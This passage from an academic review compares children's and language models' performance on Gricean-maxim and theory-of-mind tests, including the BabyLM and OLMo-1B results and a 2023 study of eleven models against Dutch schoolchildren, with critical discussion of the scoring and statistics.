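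The Strange Stories result may be too high for a different reason. Happé created the stories as an advanced test of theory of mind. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos scored the answers for relevance, informativeness and truth, but a child still got full marks by correctly stating the character's intention or state of mind, so false-belief scores would be expected to predict success. The stories also required spoken explanations, while the Cavegirl task required only a judgement of right or wrong. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos add that the overall difference between the two groups might have produced the association with theory of mind, which may not hold within each group.

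Mazzaggio and Surian studied adults and found a weak association on the kind of task where Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos found none. They asked Italian university students whether they agreed with sentences such as "Some children are humans", which is true but odd because all children are. In their second experiment, with 198 students, science students accepted an average of 2.96 of the eight odd sentences, while humanities students accepted 1.55. The science students also scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits.

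Students with more autistic traits tended to accept more of the odd sentences, but the correlation was only 0.136, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance, and it fell just short of significance. Mazzaggio and Surian also report that students who rejected more of these sentences did better on theory-of-mind tasks. They interpret their results as support for a link, but note that other researchers, including Antoniou and colleagues in 2016, do not give theory of mind a central role. A link this small is compatible with the Cavegirl result, because a study of 40 children would be very unlikely to detect it.

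### Kissine's argument and a reply to it

The linguist Mikhail Kissine drew the broader conclusion that understanding language cannot be intrinsically linked to mind reading, another name for using theory of mind. He based this on studies of autistic people who speak fluently. As Mazzarella and Noveck report, such people often understand indirect requests and draw scalar implicatures as well as others do. But many of them find it harder to judge what others are thinking, even when nobody is communicating, as in a test where participants watch short films of awkward moments and explain the characters' motives. If understanding language were intrinsically linked to mind reading, people who find mind reading difficult should have trouble with every pragmatic task.

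Mazzarella and Noveck reply that this argument works against only one version of the link, in which people use a single general ability to read minds both to predict where Sally will look for her ball and to interpret what she says. Relevance theorists think instead that people have a specialised mechanism for working out what speakers mean, separate from whatever they use to predict behaviour. On this view, someone could do poorly on a false-belief test and still interpret most remarks correctly.

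Kissine had already objected to this version, asking why autistic people would understand scalar implicatures but struggle with irony if their comprehension mechanism works. Mazzarella and Noveck answer that the mechanism can use information from other kinds of mind reading, which a listener may need for Sperber's more demanding strategies but not for a simpler one. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how these mechanisms connect and how the connections develop.

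The reply makes the link harder to test. A specialised mechanism that can work with or without help from other kinds of mind reading is compatible with almost any pattern of success and failure, unless researchers say in advance which remarks need help. The reply also gives up an assumption that comparisons between children and models often rely on, that success on a pragmatic test is good evidence of the ability that false-belief tests measure. Kissine and his critics can agree that such success is poor evidence if interpreting a remark and predicting Sally's search depend on different abilities.

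### Doubts about autism as a test case

Both sides of this debate assume that autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind. In 2019, Gernsbacher and Yergeau argued that the evidence does not support the general claim that autistic people lack it. Many autistic people pass theory-of-mind tests, and some non-autistic people fail them. They also noted that other researchers had failed to reproduce some well-known findings, and that some theory-of-mind tests do not correlate with one another. They considered the claim harmful to autistic people.

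Psychologists who explain autism through theory of mind had already responded to a related criticism. Hale and Tager-Flusberg report the objection that typically developing children first pass false-belief tests at about four, but autism appears well before then, so failing these tests cannot explain it. In response, the psychologists defined theory of mind more broadly, as a set of abilities that begin in infancy and keep developing into later childhood. Researchers also reported that autistic adolescents and adults with good language still struggled with some harder tests.

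A broader definition of theory of mind can accommodate people who pass the Sally-Anne test but find subtler tests hard. It does not help when tests do not correlate with one another, because researchers need some reason to think the tests measure one ability.

These doubts weaken comparisons between groups more than correlations between individual children's scores. If autistic people do not generally lack theory of mind, a difference between an autistic group and a typically developing group is weak evidence that pragmatics depends on it, since the groups may also differ in language, attention or interest in the task. Using correlations does not require assuming that autistic people generally lack theory of mind. The 1996 study reports both kinds of evidence, and the association with false-belief scores is more useful, though it still depends on the false-belief test being a good measure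 of theory of mind.

### Why false-belief tests also depend on conversation

To pass a false-belief test, a child has to interpret the researcher's question, which is itself a pragmatic task. Westra argues in *Talking about Minds* that young children may understand that Sally has a false belief but not realise that the question is about it. They may take "Where will Sally look for her marble?" to mean "Where will Sally have to look for the marble in order to find it?" The answer would then be the marble's actual location, which is what three-year-olds usually say.

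Siegal and Beattie tested this idea in 1991 by asking three-year-olds where Sally would look *first*. The extra word makes it clearer that the question is about Sally's next move, even if that move is a mistake. Three-year-olds tended to pass with this wording and fail with the usual one. In 1999, Surian and Leslie found the same result in young children, but a similar change did not help autistic participants. The usual question therefore seems to underestimate what some three-year-olds know about belief, while the autistic participants' difficulty did not come from the wording alone.

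Westra thinks that children misread the question because people seldom mention beliefs when they explain behaviour. If Sally opens a cookie jar, people would normally explain that she wants a cookie. Adding that she believes there are cookies in the jar would break Grice's maxim of Quantity, because this is too obvious to mention. Young children rarely hear beliefs discussed, so they do not expect a question to be about one. They learn to expect this by taking part in conversations where beliefs matter.

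Westra assumes that children can represent beliefs very early, and accepts studies that recorded where infants looked as evidence. Researchers who doubt those studies could instead explain the same findings by saying that conversation teaches children what beliefs are, even when people aren't talking about beliefs. On either view, experience of conversation affects when a child passes the false-belief task.

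Westra reviews a good deal of evidence that conversation helps children develop theory of mind. Children whose mothers talk more about thoughts and feelings pass false-belief tests earlier, as do children with older siblings. Training children to talk about mental states tends to improve their scores. Deaf children who learn to sign late pass later than deaf children of deaf parents, who do about as well as hearing children.

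The differences in experience start early. Morgan, Meristo and colleagues (2014) report in *Mental state language and quality of conversational experience in deaf and hearing children* that, in both Britain and Sweden, hearing mothers of hearing children aged 17 to 35 months talked far more about states such as thinking and knowing than hearing mothers of deaf children did.

One of Westra's examples comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a new sign language after a school for children with special needs expanded in 1977. The first pupils' version had no signs for mental states. When Pyers and Senghas gave some of these pupils a nonverbal false-belief test as adults, the signers consistently failed it. Younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language, generally passed. Several years later, after mixing with the younger signers, the older group scored considerably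 higher. They were already adults at the first test, so the brain development that might explain a four-year-old's improvement probably doesn't explain theirs.

Grammar may also help. The sentence "Sally thinks that the ball is in the box" can be true even when "the ball is in the box" is false. Some researchers have proposed that children use sentences of this form to keep track of beliefs that differ from reality. Milligan and colleagues pooled studies of language and theory of mind and found that language explained about 10% of the differences in theory-of-mind scores after they accounted for age. They could not identify any one part of language, such as this kind of sentence, that mattered more than general language ability.

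A correlation between pragmatic scores and false-belief scores could arise in several ways. Theory of mind may help children understand what speakers imply, but conversation may also help them learn about beliefs or understand the false-belief question. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's results, in which each ability contributed separately to the other, are consistent with influence in both directions.

### Where detecting a violation falls

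Irony and the Strange Stories tasks are most clearly connected with theory of mind, because the child must work out what a speaker believes or intends when the words suggest something else. For metaphors and idioms, most of the apparent connection disappears once researchers control for language ability. Any connection seems small when the child judges whether a description of a picture is informative enough and both the child and the speaker can see the picture.

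By the standard Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos propose, most of the Conversational Violations Test belongs with the picture task, because neither puppet has a false belief or hidden purpose for the child to discover. The Politeness items may be an exception. A child might reject "I hate it" by thinking about how the owner of the dress will feel, but a rule against rude remarks would work just as well.

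Language alone does not explain the scores either. The bilingual children Siegal tested did better on the test than Italian-speaking children with larger Italian vocabularies. In the 1996 study, the autistic children who could attribute false beliefs did better on a test that does not seem to require that ability.

One possible reason is that in both tests an adult asks an unusual question, and the child has to work out what kind of answer the adult wants. On the Sally-Anne test, a child may give the ball's real location because that seems more helpful. On the Conversational Violations Test, a child may point to the puppet who answered sensibly, because adults usually want children to choose the good answer. A child who quickly understands what the adult wants will do better on both tests, and this understanding may well require some theory of mind.

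Probability scoring involves no such request. If the request is why the children's scores are related to their understanding of belief, a model can match the children on all 25 items without doing the part of the test that required them to use theory of mind.

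## Small language models against six- and seven-year-olds on Gricean maxims

Askari and colleagues tested language models on an expanded version of the Conversational Violations Test, using probability scoring. Eight BabyLMs preferred the good answer on 50% to 70% of items, compared with 79% for a larger model, OLMo-1B, and 86% for the eight children. They concluded that the BabyLMs perform well below six- and seven-year-olds, and that OLMo-1B does better than the children on informativeness but worse overall.

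### How 25 exchanges became 2,250

A child will sit through only so many puppet conversations, but a model can score thousands. Askari and colleagues therefore used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to write more exchanges like the original 25. One of the originals, for Quantity I, is set in a shoe shop. Asked "What would you like to buy in this shoe-shop?", one puppet says "A pair of trainers" and the other, unhelpfully, "A pair of shoes". The expansion went like this:

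1. GPT-4 turned the exchange into a template, with a question about a type of shop, a good answer that names a particular item and a bad answer that names only a general category.
2. It wrote four new exchanges from the template. In the toy shop the answers are "A teddy bear" and "A toy", and in the bakery "A chocolate muffin" and "Something to eat".
3. It reworded each question in two more ways, such as "What are you looking for in this shoe-shop?", and left the answers alone.
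4. Two of the researchers checked all the exchanges and edited them.
5. The researchers added speakers' names. Three names give six ways to choose who asks and who answers.

The 25 originals and 100 new exchanges make 125 pairs of answers. Three wordings of each question bring the total to 375, and six combinations of names bring it to 2,250.

While editing the items, the two researchers looked for unnatural sentences, words too hard for a child, and bad answers that did not break the maxim. They also tried to remove irrelevant differences between the two answers. In the original item about best friends, one puppet names John and the other Peter, and a model might assign one name a higher probability. Using the same name in both answers avoids this problem. The Relation items could not be matched so closely, because an irrelevant answer has to be about something else.

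Each maxim has 450 items but only 25 different pairs of answers, each used 18 times. Changing "Leslie" to "Joan" will seldom change which answer a model prefers, so the 18 versions are far from independent. OLMo-1B scored 76% on Quantity I. The 95% interval for that score would be about 72% to 80% if all 450 items were independent, but counting each pair of answers once widens it to between 57% and 89%. Even that may be too narrow, since the 25 pairs come from five templates.

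The templates also multiply any fault in the originals, because each original produces 90 of the 450 items for its maxim. Some of the new Quantity I items look similar to ones that children in Italy and Slovenia had disputed. For example, "A gift" is the bad answer to a question about Christmas presents, and "On a plate" is the bad answer to "How do you prefer your pancakes?"

No child has taken the expanded test, and Askari and colleagues did not try the new items on adults either. Okanda and colleagues had given their candidate items to 30 adults and removed the ones that scored low. Only 150 of the 2,250 items are the original exchanges in their original wording. Scoring the models on those alone would give a closer comparison with the children, and other researchers could do this because the dataset is public.

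### Nine models and a worked item

The eight BabyLMs are baselines that the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on little text, release for entrants. They cover four designs, each trained once on at most 10 million tokens and once on at most 100 million. GPT-2 and Baby Llama predict text from left to right. LTG-BERT and RoBERTa are masked models, which learn by filling in words hidden from a passage. OLMo-1B, the larger model, is a left-to-right base model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 3 trillion tokens.

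Each answer's score is its average log-probability per token given the question. For a masked model, the researchers hide the answer's tokens in turn and measure the probability the model assigns to each one given the words around it, including later words in the answer. The words of a stock phrase help predict one another, so a masked model may score the phrase highly whatever the question. Askari and colleagues suggest that the left-to-right models may have done better partly because they score an answer as a continuation of the conversation.

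Common words can mislead a left-to-right model as well. One item asks "What did you eat for supper?" and offers "Tomato soup" and "A dish". The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that, after the question, a model gives "Tomato" a probability of 0.01 and then "soup" 0.5, while it gives "A" 0.2 and then "dish" 0.03. The scores are

Tomato soup: ½ × (log 0.01 + log 0.5) = −2.65

A dish: ½ × (log 0.2 + log 0.03) = −2.56

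The model fails the item by choosing "A dish", because many answers begin with "A". Both answers have two tokens, so length does not explain the error.

To find out how much the question contributed, a researcher could subtract the score that the same words get without it:

gain = (1/n) × [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)]

Suppose the invented model gives "Tomato soup" a probability of 0.00002 without the question and "A dish" 0.0001. The question then makes "Tomato soup" 250 times as probable and "A dish" only 60 times as probable. The gains are 2.76 and 2.05, so the model passes by this measure. The adjustment is biased towards rare phrases, which have more room to gain, but a large difference between the two measures would suggest that phrase frequency was determining the results on many items. Askari and colleagues propose adding more varied wording to reduce the problem.

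Another remedy is to use each answer twice. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes EWoK, a test of world knowledge in which a model must match two contexts to two targets, so it gains less from preferring a likely-sounding phrase. The Gricean dataset has the question "What is your favourite animal?" with the answers "I like pandas best" and "I like pencils best". Adding the question "What do you like to draw with?" would make each answer right once. A model that just assigned a higher probability to the pandas answer would then get one question right and the other wrong.

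### Scores by maxim

The scores in the table are percentages. For each BabyLM design, the score before the arrow is for the version trained on at most 10 million tokens, and the score after it is for the version trained on at most 100 million.

| | Quantity I | Quantity II | Quality | Relation | Politeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59 → 60 | 59 → 68 | 61 → 76 | 66 → 72 | 80 → 76 | 65 → 70 |
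| Baby Llama | 56 → 55 | 49 → 64 | 74 → 75 | 63 → 67 | 68 → 70 | 62 → 66 |
| LTG-BERT | 45 → 64 | 45 → 57 | 76 → 79 | 58 → 74 | 46 → 52 | 54 → 65 |
| RoBERTa | 33 → 51 | 36 → 47 | 64 → 67 | 60 → 68 | 57 → 59 | 50 → 58 |
| OLMo-1B (3 trillion tokens) | 76 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 67 | 79 |
| Eight children | 58 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 86 |

All four designs did better overall with more text. The average rose from 58% to 65%, with the largest gains on the two Quantity maxims.

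RoBERTa scored 33% on Quantity I, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that guessed would score that low on 25 pairs about 5% of the time, so the result could be due to chance. A model that favors short, common phrases would also be expected to score low, because the bad answers on this maxim include "A gift", "A dish" and "Some animals".

Scores on the politeness maxim hardly improved with more training text. GPT-2 trained on 10 million tokens scored highest, at 80%, while OLMo-1B scored 67% after training on 300,000 times as much text. Askari and colleagues take OLMo-1B's low score as a sign that social norms do not emerge automatically from large-scale training. But it would be surprising if GPT-2 had learned these norms from so much less text.

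The kind of text may matter more than the amount. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, the challenge's training text includes transcribed speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. People talking to children probably say "It's pretty" more often than "I hate it", and a model trained on their speech could prefer the polite answer for that reason alone.

### How far apart the models and children are

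The evidence that the BabyLMs do worse than the children is fairly strong. The best BabyLM scored 70%, well below the 80% to 90% interval for the eight children and below the 81% that Okanda's six-year-olds scored on the revised test. Its score was about the same as the 71% of Okanda's five-year-olds.

OLMo-1B's overall deficit of about 6.5 percentage points is less certain. If the 125 pairs of answers and the children's 200 answers are all independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The gap would be two points against Okanda's six-year-olds.

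OLMo-1B's lead on Quantity is also uncertain. On Quantity II it scored 83% against the children's 78%, but the children's interval runs from 62% to 88%. Its 18-point lead on Quantity I has a standard error of about 12 points, because the comparison uses 25 pairs of answers for the model and 40 children's answers. OLMo-1B would be behind Okanda's six-year-olds, who scored 81% on Quantity I.

The largest gap is on Politeness, where OLMo-1B's 67% is well below the children's interval of 80% to 97%. But it is close to the 72% scored by Okanda's adults, some of whom thought honesty could be kinder. It is unclear from the score whether OLMo-1B has a similar tolerance for honest answers or was just trained on many rude ones.

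These calculations cover only sampling error, not differences between the two tests. The children had to follow an instruction, whereas the models had to give the good answer a higher probability than the bad one. Nobody has measured how much either requirement lowers scores, so it is unclear which test is harder.

It is also unclear what a good score would predict about a model's own replies. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), who both worked on the BabyLM experiment, class it as a test of listening. They gave instruction-tuned models matching tasks as listeners and as speakers. In one pair of tasks, a model judged a finished sentence as a listener, and chose between words such as "a" and "the" to complete it as a speaker. Many of the 14 models were much better at judging, and a correct judgement did not reliably predict a correct completion of the same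 item.

That result may not apply to BabyLMs, because probability scoring does not require a judgement. A left-to-right model writes its replies using the same probabilities that decide its test score, so the test arguably resembles speaking as much as listening. But the test compares only two possible answers, and a model that prefers "With milk" to "In a cup" might write something else entirely if it answered the question freely.

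### Whether models and children find the same maxims hard

Askari and colleagues report that the BabyLMs, like children, do best on Quality and worst on Quantity. The averages for the four models trained on more text match the children's order of difficulty, with Quantity I hardest, followed by Quantity II and Politeness, and Relation and Quality easiest.

Individual models fit this pattern less well. Only five of the eight BabyLMs did clearly best on Quality. Seven did worst on a Quantity maxim, and the other, LTG-BERT trained on more text, did worst on Politeness. OLMo-1B came closest to the children's overall score, but its order of maxims is quite different, with Politeness lowest and the other four within eight points of each other.

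Askari and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how far the models agreed on the order. W was 0.80 for the four models trained on less text and 0.68 for the four trained on more. These figures describe agreement among models that had similar training text and took the same test, not agreement between models and children.

Children also don't have one fixed order of difficulty for models to match. Okanda's six-year-olds found a different maxim hardest, and the children who awarded medals in Panzeri and Foppolo's study tolerated irrelevant answers more than uninformative ones.

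The order varies for models too. Askari and colleagues describe a Korean study by Park and colleagues in which models did well on Quality and poorly on Relation when they chose a speaker's meaning from a list. When the models had to explain the meaning in their own words, the pattern reversed.

Even a stable order would not show that children and models had the same difficulty. Askari and colleagues suggest that models can learn about truthfulness from plain statements and from which words go together, while judging how much information to give requires more attention to context. A simpler explanation may be that the Quality violations are more bizarre. In the Quality items, someone owns a thousand elephants or does homework on a dragon's back. In the Quantity I items, someone who went to the zoo says they saw "Some animals", which is true and ordinary. A child or a model that noticed only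 how bizarre an answer was would find Quality easier than Quantity without understanding either maxim. Okanda and colleagues acknowledge that it was difficult to control how obvious the violations were.

Researchers could test this explanation by making the Quality violations subtle and the Quantity violations obvious. For a subtle Quality violation, the child or model could learn that Thomas had soup for supper and then hear him say it was pasta. For an obvious Quantity violation, Thomas could answer "Something." If Quality then became the harder maxim for both children and models, the original order probably came from how obvious the violations were. Comparing which items children and models miss within a single maxim would also help, although eight children are too few to show much about any one item.

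Askari and colleagues also checked whether the models that did well on one maxim did well on others. Among the four models trained on less text, scores on Relation and Politeness correlated at 0.999, and scores on the two Quantity maxims correlated at 0.953. Most correlations were weaker among the four models trained on more text. The researchers interpret this to mean that models first treat different kinds of violation alike and learn to separate them as they are trained on more text.

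Four models are too few to support that. If two sets of four numbers are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so half will be above 0.5 or below −0.5. Five maxims make ten pairs, so two groups of models give 20 correlations, and one of those would be expected to be above 0.95 or below −0.95 by chance.

The correlation of 0.999 between Relation and Politeness is hard to attribute to chance, but it could come from the models' designs, since both left-to-right models in that group beat both masked models on both maxims. For the models trained on more text, the correlation between the two maxims is about −0.3, calculated from the published scores.

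### The inference to theory of mind

Askari and colleagues write that the children's high score, 86%, likely reflects the development of theory of mind, because people with impaired theory of mind have trouble recognising what a speaker means. But Surian and colleagues reported the link with false-belief scores among the autistic children, while the 86% comes from the typically developing children, who may have reached their answers in another way.

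OLMo-1B's score of 79% may show that most of these items require little theory of mind, since a model can get them right by assigning one string of words a higher probability than another. It may instead show that predicting 3 trillion tokens of text gives a model some ability to keep track of what speakers know and want. The scores fit both explanations, and the experiment included no false-belief test for the models.

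Adding context to the items could help show whether a model is using the situation or relying on habitual associations. Askari and colleagues list the lack of context as a limitation and suggest describing situations in which the bad answer becomes the cooperative one. "In a cup" is usually a poor answer to "How do you prefer your tea?", but it is a good one at a stall that offers tea in a cup or a flask. A model that still prefers "With milk" at the stall is probably relying on a habitual association between tea and milk. If its preference changes, it is at least using the situation. To involve theory of mind more directly, the context would have to change what the questioner knows. For example, "Mr Tom" is a useful answer to "Who is your neighbour?" only if the questioner has heard of Mr Tom.

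Askari and colleagues defend the items without context by pointing out that the adults in Okanda's study could pick out the uncooperative answers and explain why. That supports the format, but those adults saw items that had passed screening.

### What OLMo-1B can stand for

Askari and colleagues call OLMo-1B a large language model and use it to show what more training text can do. They chose the one-billion-parameter version because they had limited computing power, and they list this as a limitation, along with testing only in English. OLMo-1B differs from the BabyLMs in size and in both the kind and amount of its training text, so its higher score can't be attributed to the amount of text alone.

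It is also a base model, and the training that turns a base model into a chatbot seems to matter for pragmatics. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) reports tests of 22 models at three stages: after learning to predict text, after training on example answers, and after training on people's preferences. The models had to work out what a speaker meant and explain why the speaker would choose one remark over another. Base models showed some ability, which improved with model size and the amount of training data, and both kinds of further training improved it more.

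*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* reports a larger effect of further training. Models had to decide whether an indirect reply meant yes or no. Three of the four categories of model performed close to chance, while the fourth, models tuned on instructions written for individual examples, did much better.

Larger models also differ from one another on implicature. In a 2024 study described by Askari and colleagues, Yue and colleagues tested models on dialogue from a Chinese sitcom. LLaMA 2 models with 13 billion parameters scored about half as high as people, while GPT-4 scored as high as people did. A gap between OLMo-1B and eight children is therefore poor evidence that large models in general understand conversation less well than children do.

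Some of the same researchers later used the 2025 test method on several models, varying their size, the amount of training and the kind of text (Askari, Sieker and colleagues, 2026, *Does Sensitivity to Pragmatic Norms Emerge with More Parameters, More Data, or More Conversations?*). Larger models and more data gave inconsistent gains, and different pragmatic abilities developed in different ways. This complicates the 2025 finding that every BabyLM design improved overall with more text. Improvement across the 22 models was also steadier, perhaps because those models had to interpret and explain remarks instead of just assigning probabilities to them.

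Training on conversations at a modest scale moderately improved the models' performance. Conversation also appeared to help the deaf children whom Surian and colleagues tested. But the children had taken part in conversations, where a poor answer can confuse or annoy someone, while a model trained on transcripts only has to predict the next word.

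## Eleven language models against children aged 7 to 10

Askari and colleagues relied on scores from children tested decades earlier. In 2023, van Duijn and colleagues tested theory of mind directly and recruited 73 pupils for the comparison from a Dutch school and an international school in the Netherlands. Most of the 11 models scored below the children, but the largest instruction-tuned ones often scored above them. The study used models available in late spring 2023, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

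### Three tests

The 37 younger children, aged seven and eight, took the Sally-Anne test, the second-order story about the ice-cream van and seven Strange Stories. Happé introduced the Strange Stories in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind* (1994) as a more lifelike test than the false-belief stories. Most of them are about remarks that aren't literally true. The seven that Van Duijn and colleagues used were about a lie, a game of pretend, a practical joke, a white lie, a misunderstanding, a sarcastic remark and a double bluff, in rough order of difficulty.

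In the white-lie story, a girl badly wants a rabbit for Christmas. She opens a box big enough to hold one and finds a pile of books, but says she is really happy with her present. The child has to say whether this is true, and then why the girl says it. A good explanation is that she doesn't want to hurt her parents' feelings. To give it, the child has to realise that the girl is disappointed, that her parents would be upset to know this, and that she wants them to believe she is happy.

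On these stories and the false-belief stories, a right answer to the main question earned one point. Two raters then agreed on a score for the explanation, giving one point if it was partly right and two if it was fully right. The researchers divided the total by three, so a child who gave the right answer but could not explain it scored 0.33.

The 36 older children, aged nine and ten, took the Imposing Memory test, which has two long stories and 22 statements to mark true or false. In one story, Sam has just moved to a new town and asks a classmate, Helen, where to buy stamps. Helen sends him to the wrong place, and Sam wonders whether she was playing a prank or was confused. He then asks another classmate, Pete.

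Ten of the statements are about the characters' thoughts. One third-level statement is that Helen thought Sam did not believe she knew where the stamp shop was. It contains three nested mental states: what Helen knows, what Sam believes about her knowledge, and what Helen thinks Sam believes. The other 12 statements test memory. The memory statement matching this example combines three facts: Sam was looking for the shop, he asked Helen, and he told Pete so.

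### Eleven models and three versions of each story

Four of the models were base models: Falcon, LLaMA, GPT-davinci and BLOOM. The other seven were instruction-tuned: Falcon-instruct, Flan-T5, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, PaLM2, PaLM2-chat and GPT-4. The two Falcon models were the smallest, with 7 billion parameters each. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so they collected one set of answers from each model and compared it with the average of 36 or 37 children.

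Because a model may have seen famous stories like Sally-Anne during training, the researchers wrote two more versions of each false-belief story and Strange Story. One changed only surface details such as names and objects. The other was a new story that kept only the underlying idea, such as irony or a second-order false belief. The Imposing Memory test needed no new versions because nobody had published this form of it.

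The instruction-tuned models had to explain their own answers to the false-belief questions, as the children did. The base models often gave off-topic answers, so the researchers gave them the correct answer and asked them to explain it. A base model that chose the wrong place could therefore still earn both explanation points and score 0.67.

### Results by test

The table shows which models scored above the children, averaged over the versions of each story where there were several.

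| Test | How the children took it | Models above the children |
|---|---|---|
| First-order false belief | Read on screen, typed answers | BLOOM, GPT-davinci, LLaMA, PaLM2, PaLM2-chat, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Second-order false belief | Read on screen, typed answers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Strange Stories | Read on screen, typed answers | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on almost every story; most others only on harder ones |
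| Imposing Memory | Heard the stories, saw drawings, pressed yes or no | GPT-4, except at the lowest levels |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well on the original second-order story but scored far below the children on the completely new one. Van Duijn and colleagues took this as a sign that success on false-belief tests does not extend far beyond a few standard situations.

That conclusion may depend on very little evidence. If there was only one new second-order story, as the paper's description suggests, a model could score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 on it. The children averaged 0.225, so any model that scored below them would have got no points. One wrong answer could be enough to give GPT-4 a zero, because it then had to explain that answer. Only the base version of Falcon still scored above the children on the new story. That is hard to attribute to superior theory of mind, and Falcon's instruction-tuned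 version failed every second-order question.

The researchers describe rewriting the stories only for the models, so the children's score on the new story is unknown. It might have been lower too, since the children Bianco and colleagues tested scored below chance on newly written second-order stories.

Rewording the Strange Stories made almost no difference to how the larger instruction-tuned models performed, though Flan-T5 and Falcon-instruct did much worse. GPT-4 was close to perfect throughout. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models have many chances to learn how irony, jokes and misunderstandings work, because books and online forums are full of them. The Sally-Anne story depends more on following what people do and see in a physical setting, which text may convey less well.

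The scoring could also make the Strange Stories results steadier. Each version has seven stories, so a mistake on one has less effect. A model can also get the first question right by habitually answering "no", the natural answer for a lie, a game of pretend, a white lie or a sarcastic remark. But answering "no" doesn't earn the explanation points, so this habit doesn't account for GPT-4's near-perfect scores.

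Imposing Memory was the hardest test for the models. The children scored above 85% on the memory statements at every level except the fourth, where one confusing statement lowered the average. On statements about thoughts, their scores dropped by about 22 percentage points from the first level to the second and then stayed low. Every base model and almost every instruction-tuned model scored below the children.

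The 2023 paper reports that GPT-4 scored higher than the children after the second level. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025), a thesis that reprints the study, reports that GPT-4 scored higher after the first. The five levels had ten statements about thoughts between them, so a single answer could make a large difference to the score at any level.

Van Duijn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had higher average scores across all the tests than the children, and van Dijk reports the same for PaLM2-chat. No base model reached the children's average. But that average combines younger children's scores on two tests with older children's scores on the third, so it is not the average of any one group that took all three.

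### Why the children scored so low on false belief

The seven- and eight-year-olds averaged 0.45 on the first-order story, which most children can pass before they start school, and 0.225 on the second-order story. Someone who guessed between the fountain and the swings and explained nothing would average 0.17. Van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, which takes language skills, patience and familiarity with computers. They also had to explain their answers, whereas children traditionally pass just by saying where Sally will look.

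One can't tell from these averages how many children passed in the traditional sense. If each of the 37 children answered one story of each kind, they earned about 50 of the 111 possible points on the first-order story and about 25 on the second-order one. If nobody earned explanation points after a wrong answer, anywhere from 17 to all 37 children could have known where Sally would look for the ball, and anywhere from 9 to 25 could have answered the second-order question correctly.

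Other researchers found much higher pass rates when they tested children individually and did not count explanations. In *Revisiting the Strange Stories* (White, Hill and colleagues, 2009), 93% of 41 typically developing children passed the Sally-Anne test and 90% passed the ice-cream-van story. Those children were older, averaging 9.6 years, which explains part of the difference. But if 24 of the 37 children had passed, about the usual proportion for seven-year-olds, only one point would have been left for all their explanations together.

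The children's low scores are easy to beat. A model that answered "the fountain" but gave a useless explanation would score 0.33 on the second-order story, well above the children's 0.225. If researchers scored only the choice of place and used the pass rate from White and colleagues, a model would have to be right about 90% of the time to match the children.

The children's Strange Stories scores may be too low for the same reason. Happé gave 24 of these stories to 26 typically developing children with an average age of 8.6, and they explained 21 correctly on average. They also worked alone and wrote their answers, but they spent only ten minutes a day on the stories, and their teacher helped with reading and spelling. Happé also marked each explanation only as right or wrong. All the children had passed first- and second-order false-belief tests beforehand, so they may have been more able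 than the Dutch sample.

Having to type their answers may have affected children's scores most on the hardest stories. In Happé's double bluff story, a captured soldier knows his enemies expect him to lie, so he truthfully tells them his army's tanks are in the mountains to make them search by the sea. A child can explain a simple lie in a few words ("so she won't get into trouble"), but explaining the double bluff takes a much longer sentence. Van Duijn and colleagues found that the models pulled further ahead as the stories became more complex. Some of that gap could come from children who understood the story but did not type out the full explanation.

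Some of the extra difficulty is relevant to theory of mind, because an explanation helps to separate a child who understands Sally's belief from one who guessed. Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues, in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement*, describe open-ended answers as valid indicators of theory of mind, though laborious to score. Asking children to explain their answers aloud would keep this advantage without testing their typing.

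### Task demands can hide what a model can do

Models can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology and tested whether such demands affect weaker models more. They distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand because the test then also requires reading.

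Hu and Frank tested the same knowledge in two ways in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On reasoning problems, they either had the model produce an answer or compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. For grammar, they either compared the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs", or asked the model which was more grammatical. For word prediction, they either measured the model's predictions directly or asked it which word was likely to come next.

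For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the effect of the extra demands as

demand gap = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)]

where p is the proportion correct on the less demanding version and q the proportion correct on the more demanding one. Suppose a small model gets 60% right when choosing among answers and 20% when producing them, while a large model gets 90% and 80%. The gaps are 1.79 and 0.81, so the extra demands hide more of what the small model can do.

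The gap generally shrank as models got larger, though the trend was not statistically significant for one of the two kinds of reasoning, and one family of models showed little change. Hu and Frank also followed OLMo-7B through its training and found that the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

Their results are relevant to both comparisons with children, although they did not test theory of mind. The OLMo models, including the one-billion-parameter version that Askari and colleagues used, did little better than chance when asked which sentence was more grammatical. If Askari and colleagues had asked OLMo-1B to pick the silly answer, as Surian and colleagues asked the children, its score might have fallen from 79% to nearly 50%. The base models' low scores in van Duijn and colleagues' study could also reflect trouble with the format or with long prompts, as the researchers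 suggest.

Van Duijn and colleagues checked whether open questions were a particular problem, and found that models that did poorly on closed questions also did poorly on open ones. But a base model still has to treat the text as a question to answer a closed question, so the check does not show how the models would have done with probability scoring.

### What equal conditions would mean

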